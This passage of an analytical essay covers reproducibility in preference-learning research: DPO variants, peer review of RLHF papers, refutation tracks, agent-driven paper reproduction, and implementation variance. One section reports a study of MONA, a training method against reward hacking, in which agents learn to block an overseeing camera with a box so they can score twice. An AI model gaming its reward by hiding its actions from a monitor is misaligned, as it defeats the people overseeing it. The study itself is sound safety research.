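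Suppose the reference margin is −3, the policy's margin is −1 and β is 1. The policy still favours the wrong answer, but its margin is 2 higher than the reference's, so DPO gives the pair a weight of only σ(−2), or 0.12. HyPO gives it a weight of σ(1), or 0.73, so training keeps correcting the mistake.

A reviewer can read the one-line change in a minute, and a team with a working DPO set-up can test it in a day while keeping everything else the same. But the headline results also use a reference model already trained with SimPO and an extra margin of 10. On Llama, the complete system beat DPO by 8.9 points on average, compared with about 4.7 without those two additions. A team that adds only the one line would therefore get roughly half of the reported gain. To get the rest, it would first have to train and tune a good SimPO model.

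Methods that don't fit are at a disadvantage. Yuan and colleagues leave out RLHF methods that sample during training because HyPO belongs to the family that learns from fixed pairs. That limit is fair for one paper, but if every paper in the family sets it, the families never get compared, which is the last step of the adoption hypothesis. TRL's rules could reinforce the pattern. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* announcement, a method moves from "experimental" to "stable" based on how much people use it relative to the work of maintaining it. The policy is sensible for a small team, but it means an awkward method has to become popular before it gets the support that would help it become popular. ORPO is still experimental, although it did well in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests once they had separated its SFT stage.

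### What laboratories disclose

The libraries show which methods outsiders use, but there is less evidence about the leading laboratories, and it is older. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that PPO had produced ChatGPT and Claude, but that describes early versions of both and is little evidence about the models of 2026. Ivison and colleagues list Mixtral-Instruct, from the French company Mistral, among the models trained with DPO. Limozin and colleagues write that the published recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, both from Chinese companies, made SFT followed by reinforcement learning the standard approach for reasoning models.

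Naming an algorithm is a small part of disclosure. Djuhera and colleagues point out that most developers of leading models keep their preference pairs private, and Ivison and colleagues' evidence indicates that the data probably matters more than the choice between PPO and DPO. Software settings also matter. Limozin and colleagues could identify the library that ReLIFT, one of the mixed methods, used for SFT, but they could not tell whether the optimizer bug had affected that baseline because the ReLIFT team had not released its training configuration.

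PPO's low standing in open libraries is poor evidence about its use inside companies. A laboratory with its own tested code has already found the missing details, and it has the computing resources for PPO's memory and sampling demands. In 2024, Xu and colleagues noted a split, with PPO in products and DPO in academic papers. We would expect this split if missing details discourage adoption, but a difference in computing budgets would also produce it.

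## What peer reviewers can and cannot check

Peer review lets someone outside the team ask for a missing setting while the authors still have the code at hand and a reason to answer. Many preference-learning papers go to NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICLR or ICML, the largest machine-learning conferences. Three or four volunteers usually review and score each submission separately. The authors reply, the reviewers can change their scores, and a more senior volunteer, the area chair, recommends acceptance or rejection.

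Other researchers don't always wait for the review decision before trying a method. Several groups had found settings that worked for DPO before the conference that accepted the paper met in December 2023.

### The cost of a review and of a rerun

A reviewer receives a paper of eight to ten pages, usually with an appendix and sometimes with a folder of code. The conferences don't generally require reviewers to study the appendix or run the code. Reviewers have a few weeks to review several papers alongside their normal work, so four hours on one paper would be a careful reading. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's summariser paper, came with a 27-page supplement, as one of its NeurIPS reviewers remarked.

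Another reviewer of that paper pointed out that optimising the largest summariser took 320 GPU-days, and that the team had presumably done this many times during development. Repeating it once would take 40 days on a machine with eight GPUs.

DPO takes much less compute. Yuan and colleagues report 7.2 hours for one run, so comparing two methods with five seeds each would take 72 hours of machine time. The reviewer could do other things during the runs, but would still have to install the right libraries, prepare the data and work out whether a low score came from the method or the installation. Even then, five seeds per method might be too few to confirm a gain of 2 points.

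### Errors that a reader can find

Reviewers can find some errors just by working through the equations. Before introducing HyPO, their one-line change to DPO, Yuan and colleagues review the theory behind DPO. They multiply the reward by β in one equation and divide it by β in the next, although both equations describe the same optimal policy. They also define β as 1/τ, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. In the derivation of DPO, the β in the loss is the strength of that penalty, so it should equal τ. The error needn't affect the experiments, because DPO code takes β directly and never uses τ. But someone who converted a good KL coefficient of 0.1 with the printed formula would start with a β of 10, which is 100 times too large.

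Reviewers can check headline percentages just as easily. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. A relative improvement divides the gain by the baseline's score, so the same gain gives a larger percentage on a lower baseline. A 6-point gain is a 40% improvement on a baseline of 15 but a 15% improvement on a baseline of 40. The relative improvement also depends on the measure. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, HyPO's raw win rate is 53% higher than DPO's in relative terms, but its length-controlled win rate is only 11% higher.

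Averages can hide a single unusual task. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write reward functions for simulated robots, which is related to preference learning and raises similar questions for reviewers. They score each method on six tasks, where 0 is the result of rewarding only success and 1 is the result of using a reward function written by human experts. Their method averages 2.49, and the best rival, RF-Agent, averages 2.15.

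Recalculating those averages from the published results shows that one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, supplies more than half of the total for the new method, R2E. Each score is divided by the result of the experts' reward function, which worked badly on that task, so R2E scores 8.1 and RF-Agent 6.6. On the other five tasks, R2E averages 1.36 and RF-Agent 1.26, and R2E's lead falls from 0.34 to about 0.11.

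A reader can also ask which sources of variation a paper's random seeds capture. Chang and colleagues generate 16 candidate reward functions per round, train a robot on each and keep a pool of the five best. They then evaluate the top one from the final pool with five seeds. If they ran the search only once per task, those seeds capture variation in training the robot but not in the search for a reward function. A reviewer can find out how many times they ran the search by asking, but measuring how much a second search would differ requires running it.

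Claims that a model is the best are harder to judge. *SimPO* (2024) presents a tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-9B as the strongest open-source model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It reports a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 59.1% on Arena-Hard. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, the tuned model ranked 25th in September 2024 and the original Gemma 36th. A reviewer can look for missing rivals in the table and see that the claim holds for one date. The users' votes also help check a result that otherwise rests on judge models. None of this shows how much of the improvement came from SimPO's loss and how much from the data or the tuning.

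The limits of reading can be set out by question.

| Question | What reading can settle | What needs a run |
|---|---|---|
| Does the loss follow from the theory? | Whether the algebra is right | Whether the code computes that loss |
| Is the comparison fair? | Which baselines are missing, how many settings each method got | Whether a baseline would improve with more tuning |
| Is the gain larger than the noise? | The number of seeds, what the error bars include | How much the results really vary |
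| Is the description complete? | Whether the expected settings are there | Whether an unexpected setting is missing |

Reviewers of an RLHF paper are unlikely to ask where the optimizer adds ε or whether the end token and the padding token are the same. Huang and colleagues found these details by comparing programs rather than by reading more carefully.

Reviewers can also read samples of a model's output without rerunning the experiments. OpenAI's team put samples from all its summarisers on a website without selecting the best ones, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers found them informative. Anyone can judge in a few minutes whether such summaries are good. This would expose a model that had learned to write nonsense for a high reward, but it wouldn't verify a win rate of 61%.

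### What reviewers asked about three early papers

The public reviews of three papers show how this works in practice. The papers describe the 2017 system that learned from people's choices between clips, a 2018 system that added human demonstrations, and the 2020 summariser. All three came from researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind or both, and the conference accepted them, so these examples can't show how reviewers treat weaker papers or less well-known teams.

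None of the three reviewers of the paper by Christiano and colleagues asked for code, seeds or hyperparameters. One called the work an extension of earlier methods "without any major difficulties". Rahtz later spent eight months rebuilding the system. The reviewer was assessing the idea, not its implementation, but the review gave readers no warning of how much work the implementation would take. Another question came closer to reproducibility, when a reviewer asked how the system gets two different clips to compare. The clips could differ because the policy acts partly at random or because they start from different situations, and anyone rebuilding the system has to know which.

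The reviewers were more interested in why artificial preference labels sometimes produced better agents than the true reward did. One reviewer objected that such labels should do strictly worse, since they contain only part of the information in the reward, and found the paper's explanation unsatisfying. This objection is a good reason to ask for more analysis, but it doesn't prove that anything was wrong, because an approximate reward can be easier to learn from than an exact one.

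Another reviewer suspected that people judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks, not only by the reward earned so far. A person might prefer a robot that has just got to its feet over one that has fallen, although neither has moved forward. A reward learned from such preferences would give the agent useful early guidance. This explanation can't account for the result with artificial labels, because the program that made them only added up the true reward within each clip. The reviewers could only ask for the new experiments needed to decide between the remaining explanations.

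The NIPS reviewers of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) worried mainly about its simulated labellers. The paper's system first imitates human players, then improves its play from preferences. In most of the experiments, these preferences came from a program with access to the game's score. One reviewer noted that human labels nearly always gave worse results than the program's, and feared that the program was just passing the score to the agent in another form. If so, the fair comparison would be with the imitation method given direct access to the score.

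A second reviewer found a real weakness from reading alone, by asking whether the program had to choose between clips worth 2,000 and 2,003 points. The program would always get such a pair right, while a person watching the screen would probably be guessing. Three years later, Lee and colleagues accounted for this difference in their *B-Pref* benchmark with a simulated labeller that declares a tie when two clips have similar scores.

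A reviewer also saw in one graph that the learned reward and the game's real score did not move together, and asked whether the final play was still acceptable. Someone who saw only the learned reward would have thought training was going well.

One reviewer asked what would happen if the annotators spent the same hours playing more demonstration games instead of comparing clips, a question the summariser study later also left open. That reviewer stayed at "weak accept" after the authors replied. The reviewer who had asked about close clips raised their score but still called the perfect labeller a strong assumption.

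### What the summariser's authors changed

The 2020 reviews contain the clearest disagreement about missing detail. One reviewer said that the paper left out many details and that a conference paper should make sense without its appendix. Another couldn't find the total number of human comparisons and inferred from a graph that there were at least 64,000. Yet all four NeurIPS reviewers answered "Yes" under reproducibility. Huang and colleagues later needed the released code and some guesswork to rebuild the system.

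Two reviewers asked for additional comparisons with PEGASUS, a Google summariser, and with OpenAI's own 2019 work on human preferences. The authors agreed that this would be ideal but said that comparisons with other systems trained on human preferences were expensive. They promised a longer discussion of earlier work instead, and argued from PEGASUS's published results that it would probably do worse than their system. Reviewers have little power to insist on a new experiment if they like the rest of the paper.

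Reviewers sometimes raise questions that a paper's existing experiments already address. One reviewer argued that human feedback would be pointless if training on ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a human-written summary, worked equally well. The authors had tested this and found that optimising for ROUGE did significantly worse, but the result was in the appendix. Another reviewer thought the news experiments showed that the model still needed training on news articles. The authors replied that their graph showed it did not.

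After the authors replied, one reviewer raised their score from 6 to 7, and another, who admitted to having underestimated the work, went from 2 to 6. These changes raised the average of the four scores by 1.25 points without any new experiments. A reply can help correct a low score from a reviewer who missed something, but it is much less useful for finding a fault that the authors don't know about.

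The visible changes were mostly to presentation. The reviewer who raised their score from 2 to 6 had recommended listing the contributions at the end of the introduction, and Stiennon and colleagues do so in the published version of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), describing them as "four-fold". In the NeurIPS meta-review, the area chair asked for important results to move from the appendix to the main text.

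The authors refused to accept one of the reviewer's objections, that a close working relationship with labellers couldn't count as a contribution. They answered that training the labellers, monitoring how often they agreed and giving them feedback had been important for the results, and that teams using anonymous crowd workers were getting worse data. They also conceded that such practices are hard to test by removing them one at a time. If they are right, the formulas and code leave out part of what made the system work.

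### Checklists and what "yes" means

NeurIPS has since tried to make authors consider these things before they submit. Every paper must now include a checklist on matters such as its claims, limitations, experimental settings, error bars, computing resources and code. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and briefly justify each answer. NeurIPS does not require code, and reviewers are not allowed to reject a paper just because it has none, unless the code is central to the contribution. Authors who don't provide code must still provide "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as a clear description of a new algorithm or access to a new model.

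ICLR has relied on a voluntary reproducibility statement, a paragraph that directs readers to the proofs, data details and code. Yuan and colleagues' statement for HyPO is an example. ICML has encouraged authors to submit code and told them that providing it can count in their favour. Reviewers must then decide how to use this material. In its 2026 guide, ICLR asks them for timely and substantive reviews.

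An honest "yes" can leave out most of what a rebuilder needs.

| Subject | A truthful basis for "yes" | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail to reproduce | The learning rate, β and dataset are in the appendix | The handling of padding, the library versions |
| Code available | The authors released a program that runs the finished model | The program that trained it |
| Error bars | The intervals reflect the choice of test prompts | Variation between training seeds |
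| Computing resources | The authors give GPU-hours for the final runs | How much tuning each method got |

The example about code resembles a real case. Stiennon and colleagues announced in their paper that they were releasing their comparisons and their inference code, which generates summaries with a finished model. That was generous by the standards of 2020, and the files later helped Huang and colleagues, but nobody can repeat the training with inference code alone.

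NeurIPS guidance addresses some of these gaps by telling authors to state which sources of variation their error bars cover and to disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments. Reviewers can therefore learn much more from reading the justifications than from only looking for a "yes". If half of all papers lacked an essential setting, and reviewers approved every complete paper and 80% of the incomplete ones, their approval would raise the chance that a paper was complete from 50% to only 56%.

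Most evidence on whether such measures work concerns what authors disclose. When NeurIPS introduced a checklist and a policy encouraging code sharing in 2019, the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half the year before to about three-quarters. The policy may not explain the whole increase, because researchers were becoming more willing to share code anyway. The figure also doesn't show how many of the programs would run or reproduce the published results.

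Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers. He succeeded more often when a paper stated its hyperparameters and was easy to read, but papers whose authors had released code were not significantly more reproducible. Raff avoided looking at the code, so his results don't show how much it helps someone who uses it. They suggest that a link to a repository is a poor sign that a paper describes its method completely. Reviewers may improve that description more by asking for a full table of settings than by asking whether code exists.

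### Two committees for the same paper

Conferences have also tested how consistent their decisions are. In 2014, NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two independent committees without telling the reviewers which papers were in the experiment. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them.

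Those percentages make review look more consistent than it was, because both committees rejected most papers. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them. The overlap between accepted papers is more informative. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. With random decisions, that figure would have been 75%, so review does better than chance, but the outcome still depends a good deal on who happens to read the paper.

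Two committees can disagree about a paper without either making a factual mistake. Two careful readers of the summariser paper could agree that its experiments were excellent and its method old, and still disagree about whether it belonged at the conference. The experiments comparing committees measured consistency, and two committees could agree perfectly while overlooking the same missing seed runs. The organisers of the 2014 experiment later compared reviewers' quality scores with citations and found no correlation among the accepted papers. This is weak evidence about whether reviewers can recognise sound work, because citations measure attention and the accepted papers had all passed the same review.

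Someone choosing between preference-learning methods can therefore treat acceptance as modest evidence that a paper is clear and interesting, but as little added evidence for a reported 2-point gain over DPO.

### Reviewer load and machine-written reviews

The growing number of submissions has made careful reading harder. NeurIPS received about 1,700 submissions in 2014, 9,100 in 2021 and more than 21,000 in 2025. At four reviews per paper, the 2025 conference needed over 80,000 reviews. The organisers have had to recruit many inexperienced reviewers, who are less likely to know which settings usually cause problems in preference training.

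Some reviewers now have a language model write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as entirely machine-written. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and detectors make mistakes. But if the software wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, that would explain only about 600 of the roughly 16,000 reviews it flagged.

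Language models can also help people write better reviews. At ICLR 2025, the organisers gave randomly selected reviewers automatic feedback on vague or mistaken comments, and 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. Reviewers therefore found some of the advice worth using, but the revision rate doesn't measure whether the conference made better decisions or found more errors.

A machine that only reads a paper can check the same kinds of things as a human reader. It could probably notice the inverted β in HyPO or recalculate the R2E averages in seconds, and it can read all 27 pages of a supplement. But it can't tell from the text that a program gives the padding token the wrong position. There is also a risk that authors and reviewers will use similar models, producing papers that look complete and reviews that look thorough without being so. None of the evidence above measures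 how often that happens.

### Whether review should verify results

Critics of the current peer review system say that reviewers reward novelty and higher scores even though they can't verify the scores. Its defenders reply that a reviewer's job is to filter out bad reasoning, and that other researchers should verify the results later.

The public reviews only partly support the complaint about novelty. Reviewers of all three papers objected that the methods were mostly combinations or larger versions of earlier ones, but the conference accepted all three. In the NeurIPS meta-review, the area chair says the summariser has little technical novelty but recommends it for its strong results and useful dataset. All three papers had results impressive enough to outweigh this objection. Reviewers might have rejected a modest replication from a small university for lacking novelty, and we can't tell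 from accepted papers how many such studies they reject.

The complaint about unverified scores has better support. The reviewer who raised their score from 2 to 6 cited the paper's "impressive results", which nobody on the panel had reproduced. Rewarding unverified results gives authors a reason to use their compute to improve the headline number instead of running more seeds or tuning the baseline better. That incentive would be weaker if reviewers accepted a clearly stated tie, but the reviews of successful papers contain no examples of this.

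Defenders of peer review can point to reviewers who saw what was wrong or incomplete without training any models. Reviewers questioned the perfect simulated labeller before *B-Pref* existed. One reviewer of the summariser asked how the quality and diversity of the preference pairs affected the reward model, and Djuhera and colleagues' comparison of datasets five years later showed that the question was important.

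Peer review still misses many flaws. Christiano and colleagues ran each experiment with real human feedback only once, and none of the reviewers mentioned this, although it is clear from the text. Missing seeds, weak baselines and misleading averages are all the kinds of problem that defenders of peer review say reviewers should catch. The consistency experiments suggest that a different panel might have raised different objections.

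Leaving verification for later is reasonable when a rerun takes 320 GPU-days, but only if the paper gives later researchers enough information to do it. Reviewers could help with little effort by asking for the exact configuration files, every hyperparameter value tried for each method, and the saved answers and judge verdicts behind a win rate, all of which authors normally have on disk. One reviewer of the summariser paper suggested adding a table of contents to the appendix. A request for the training configuration would have taken no longer to write, and Huang and colleagues could then have made fewer guesses.

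## Checking results after publication

People who test a paper after publication aren't limited to the few weeks that reviewers have. They may publish a replication report on their attempt to get the same result, or a critique of the original conclusions. The authors can also correct the paper or its code.

### Replication reports

The best-known organised effort is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau launched at ICLR in 2018. Participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported their findings. Early-career researchers did much of the work, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge.

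Conferences usually reward novelty, so the organisers had to find other ways to give participants credit. According to NeurIPS's blog announcement *MLRC 2026*, reports originally appeared in ReScience, a journal for reproductions. Since 2023, reports have gone to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which reviews papers all year and gives suitable ones a "reproducibility certification". In May 2026, for example, TMLR certified a four-author study of FairDICE, a reinforcement-learning method (TMLR, 2026).

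MLRC became an official track of NeurIPS in 2026. TMLR must first accept a report, and then a committee checks that it suits the track. The authors present it at the conference alongside the ordinary papers, but it doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The announcement says that careful reports that fail to reproduce a result are as welcome as those that confirm one.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to claims published from 2025 onwards. This excludes new reproductions of the 2020 summariser and the original DPO paper, although preference learning still relies heavily on older papers. A study of a recent DPO variant would qualify.

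### Corrections that don't reach the reader

Journals can attach a correction to a paper or retract it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the large machine-learning conferences mostly leave corrections and retractions to a paper's authors. ICLR allows public comments on its review site, but few people read them.

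One of their examples comes from the summariser paper by Stiennon and colleagues. It is a formula for the KL divergence between the outputs that best-of-n selection picks and the model's ordinary ones:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Later researchers used the formula to study what happens when a policy is optimised too hard against a reward model. The formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is actually an upper bound on the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original one. Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, each with a probability of 0.5. Best-of-2 returns the better one 75% of the time, so the true divergence is 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, or 0.13, while the formula gives 0.19. With n = 64, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.17.

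The formula is nearly exact if each of the model's possible outputs is very unlikely. That may well be true of 40-token summaries, in which case the error did little harm. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked this in the affected studies.

After a bug in a library is fixed, a developer who updates the library gets the repaired version, perhaps without noticing, but papers that used the faulty version still report the old numbers. Limozin and colleagues had to retrain the SFT baselines to show that the DeepSpeed bug had changed published conclusions.

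There are no systematic figures on how many readers of a paper also see its critiques. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique in *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal, that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. They also cite the paper on Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, which has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. These two cases were chosen to make a point, so they can't establish a typical rate, and citations are a poor measure of how many people read a paper.

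### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to publish critiques in a track as prestigious as their other tracks. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about an important claim. The original authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

They chose "refutations and critiques" over "reproducibility" because a reproducible result can still be misleading. If a team reran a comparison with a badly tuned baseline and got the same win rates, the rerun might count as a successful replication, but in a critique the team could explain why the conclusion doesn't follow.

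Schaeffer and colleagues argue that critiques have a harder time in review, because reviewers may not care about the work being criticised or may have links to the people who did it. They are answering the objection that the main tracks already accept good critiques, including one questioning progress in deep reinforcement learning that won an award at NeurIPS in 2021.

Others might fear that a dedicated track would attract petty or hostile submissions. The proposed answer is to reject complaints about minor details and give the original authors a right of reply. That seems workable, though the earlier discussion of end tokens and optimizers suggests that it isn't always obvious which details are minor, and somebody would have to decide.

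Critiques can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one whose authors claimed to have broken a defence against adversarial images, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. A track for refutations may also select for mistaken ones. If 100 teams each retest a sound method and 20 fail by accident, the track might receive 20 papers, all wrong, while the 80 confirmations go elsewhere or stay unpublished.

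Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the NeurIPS 2025 position paper track. They acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because reviewed evidence on critiques is scarce. The 2026 reproducibility track meets some of their demands, such as visibility and credit, and it reduces the selection problem by being open to confirmations. But it differs from the track they asked for, because reproducibility has to be a submission's central focus and the published rules don't guarantee a link from the original paper to the new one.

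### Retesting MONA

A 2026 study of MONA shows how broadly a single paper can use the word "reproduction". MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is a training method meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the intended task. It doesn't use preference pairs, but it depends on an approval signal that serves much the same purpose as a reward model.

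The test environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid where the agent is supposed to score once while a camera watches. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can score twice. An agent trained on its total reward learns to block the camera because this earns 2 points instead of 1.

MONA makes the agent consider only the next h steps, and an overseer who can see further ahead rates each action. The agent maximises the expected value of

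Σ γ^k · Approval(state, action), summed from k = 0 to h − 1,

where γ discounts later steps. With h = 1, only the approval of the current action counts. If the overseer gives 0 for pushing the box towards the camera and 1 for moving towards the goal, the agent moves towards the goal. The later payoff from blocking the camera never enters the calculation. But if the overseer bases approval on the score achieved, the incentive to block the camera can return through the approval signal.

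The original team left open how well MONA works with imperfect approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the published results and then studied that question. The three parts of the work provide very different evidence.

| Part | What Heath did | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular version, which calculates the value of each action directly | Reran the public method with the published settings | Complete |
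| PPO with ordinary reward or exact approval | Read the results from the original team's saved files | About 1 million steps, by the original team |
| PPO with learned approval | Wrote new code and trained new agents, mostly with one seed | 768 to 3,072 steps |

The saved files show reward hacking in 91.5% of cases with ordinary reinforcement learning and in 0.0% with MONA. This result, which Heath calls confirmation, establishes only that the public files contain the contrast the original team described. It is weaker evidence than a rerun because nobody retrained the PPO agents.

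For the new experiments, Heath trained one simple classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, then subtracted the second's output from the first's to get the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked in testing, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval.

That agent trained for 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes of 50 steps each, compared with 20,000 such episodes in a million-step run. Blocking the camera and then scoring twice takes a fairly long sequence of correct moves, and an agent that can rarely score once is unlikely to have discovered it. Heath likewise writes that an agent that fails at everything "has no opportunity to hack".

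A useful control would be an agent trained on ordinary reward for 1,536 steps. If it also never hacked, we couldn't tell from the test whether the method prevents hacking or the agent had trained too briefly to learn it. Heath's software can run this control, but the main results compare the short runs with the original million-step runs.

Using a single seed is also a problem, because one training run without hacking rules out, at 95% confidence, only a hacking probability above 95%. Ten such runs would lower that limit to 26%, and 59 would lower it to 5%. Testing the same trained agent for more episodes doesn't lower it, because the limit applies to how often training produces an agent that hacks.

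None of this counts against MONA. Longer training with learned approval might restore the agent's ability, bring back the hacking, or both. Heath acknowledges these limits. The code includes modified PPO training and interchangeable kinds of approval, so it is a good starting point for somebody with more computing time.

### Agents that rebuild papers

Heath used language-model agents to write part of the code and run some of the experiments. Other researchers have tried giving agents all of the work. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers from scratch, without looking at the original teams' code.

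OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide each reproduction into small requirements, 8,316 in all. Each requirement concerns whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, or whether its results matched the paper's. A judge model marks each requirement as met or not, and the score is a weighted average of these marks. If code requirements have half the weight for a paper, an agent that meets 60% of them and nothing else scores 30% without reproducing any results.

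The best agent in the original tests, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. Agents earned most of their credit for writing code and very little for matching results. These are early-2025 models, so the figures are a starting point and don't show what agents can do in late 2026.

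Other benchmarks use more direct grading. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to reproduce known improvements to the training code of a small language model. Graders can check whether the new program trains faster instead of using a long list of requirements.

In July and August 2026, Hugging Face ran a much larger test, inviting people to use their coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge checked the logbooks claim by claim.

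| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 (11%) |

The speed is impressive, but the percentages are easy to misread. The organisers' software extracted 35,908 claims, or about 16 per paper. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of true claims, and its errors were independent, 28% of papers with 16 tested claims would have at least one "falsified" claim even if all their claims were true. A paper with 16 claims can just as easily meet the standard of "at least one verified claim".

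The work also differed from PaperBench's. In its guide for agents, Hugging Face told them to read the original code where it was available, so many of the successes were probably closer to reruns than reimplementations. Verified claims counted towards a place on the leaderboard, which gave participants a reason to choose claims that were easy to confirm. On its event page, Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in GPU credit, while one run of OpenAI's 2019 preference-training code costs about $3,000.

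The 242 papers with conflicting results are perhaps the most interesting. Different teams, each with a capable agent, tested the same paper and disagreed. To find out why, somebody has to implement one idea repeatedly under controlled conditions.

### One idea in several implementations

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Run Is Not an Idea* and called the problem the "implementation lottery". For each of 13 small classification tasks, such as predicting a category from a table of measurements, a DeepSeek model wrote four ideas for improving a standard program. Each idea specified a mechanism, such as early stopping, but left ordinary choices open, such as how long to wait before stopping.

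Coding agents then implemented every idea three times in each of two set-ups, starting a new session each time. One set-up was limited to four model calls, while the other let the agent read and edit files over many turns. This produced 13 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 312 implementations. A separate model that did not see the scores checked whether each program followed its idea. Finally, the team ran each working program unchanged with three seeds.

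This design separates three sources of variation in the scores on a task.

| Source | Limited set-up | Agentic set-up |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | 61% | 51% |
| The implementation | 33% | 45% |
| The seed | 6% | 4% |

The implementation contributed more than five times as much variance as the seed in one set-up and more than ten times as much in the other. Failed programs stayed in the analysis with a penalty, so some of the implementation's share comes from programs that didn't work or strayed from the idea.

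Ning and colleagues next estimated how often testing only one implementation of each idea would lead to the wrong winner. They took the winning idea from one set of implementations and checked whether it also won on the average of the other two sets. It lost in 10 of 39 decisions (25.6%) with the limited set-up and 17 of 39 (43.6%) with the agentic one. The 95% intervals are wide, at 8–46% and 21–67% respectively.

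Their main example is an idea that adds products of pairs of features to the data. Its rival scored +0.46% every time.

| Implementation | Score | Winner on this implementation | Average of the other two | Winner on that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.31% | Feature products | −0.70% | Rival |
| 2 | +0.46% | Feature products, by a tie-break | +0.23% | Rival |
| 3 | −1.85% | Rival | +1.39% | Feature products |

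All three decisions reverse, and all three programs followed the idea. However, the test set has only 231 items, and the programs got five more, one more, and four fewer right than the standard program. The third program also used a lower learning rate and weaker regularisation. The idea allowed this, but it means that "implementation" here includes the kind of tuning that can decide a comparison between DPO and SimPO.

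Ties also affect the overall rates. When Ning and colleagues counted a reversal only if the two sets of tied winners had no idea in common, and used every combination of implementations, the rates fell to 13.7% and 32.5%. On average, the wrong choices lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Weak ideas could have caused some of the reversals, so another model reviewed the 52 ideas without seeing the results. It found duplicates and a few that did not really change the standard program. Removing the doubtful ones left reversal rates between 33% and 44%. In a smaller trial on predicting the properties of materials, the implementation accounted for an even larger share, 71% and 82%, but the trial covered only three tasks.

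Ning and colleagues later repeated the audit with a different DeepSeek model and ideas from four fixed families. The share of the variance attributed to the idea changed considerably.

| Audit | Limited set-up | Agentic set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original 13 tasks | 61% | 51% |
| 12 new tasks | 56% | 85% |
| Those 12 tasks and 6 more | 83% | 91% |

In the last audit, choosing ideas by the average of five implementations was not significantly better than choosing by one. If some ideas are clearly better than others, even a sloppy test will usually find them, so the 44% reversal rate depends on which ideas are being compared. In all three audits, however, implementations of the same idea varied more than reruns of the same program. Among working programs that the reviewing model judged faithful, the standard deviation was 0.9 to 2.6 accuracy points between implementations and 0.4 to 0.8 between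 seeds.

### What a failed reimplementation shows

Given these spreads, extra seeds are less useful than they seem. Suppose one method is truly 2 points better than another, and the spreads are those from the original limited set-up (2.0 points between implementations and 0.9 between seeds). If the scores are roughly normal, a test with one implementation of each method and one seed picks the worse method 26% of the time. Running ten seeds of each implementation reduces this only to 24%. Using three separate implementations of each method, with one seed each, reduces it to 13%.

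A team that implements a method once, runs it with ten seeds and finds no gain has good evidence about its own implementation but weaker evidence about the method. How much weaker depends on how often a competent team would make a mistake when implementing a method that works.

Suppose that half of all new methods work, that a reimplementation of a working method shows the gain 70% of the time, and that a reimplementation of a useless method appears to show one 10% of the time. If one reimplementation fails to show the gain, the chance that the method works falls from 50% to 25%, which is reason to doubt the method but not to drop it. After three independent failures, the chance is below 4%.

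It is difficult to make replication attempts independent. If the paper leaves out an essential setting, three teams working from its text can all fail for the same reason, and the second and third failures add almost no evidence. This could easily have happened to anyone who tried PPO on programming problems without advantage normalisation. Agents built on the same model may also fill a gap in the same way, so ten automated attempts could provide far less evidence than ten independent ones.

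A failed reproduction is more informative if the team first shows that its code can reproduce the baseline, tries several reasonable settings and asks the original authors what might be missing. It is most informative when somebody finds the cause, as Limozin and colleagues did with the SFT baselines.

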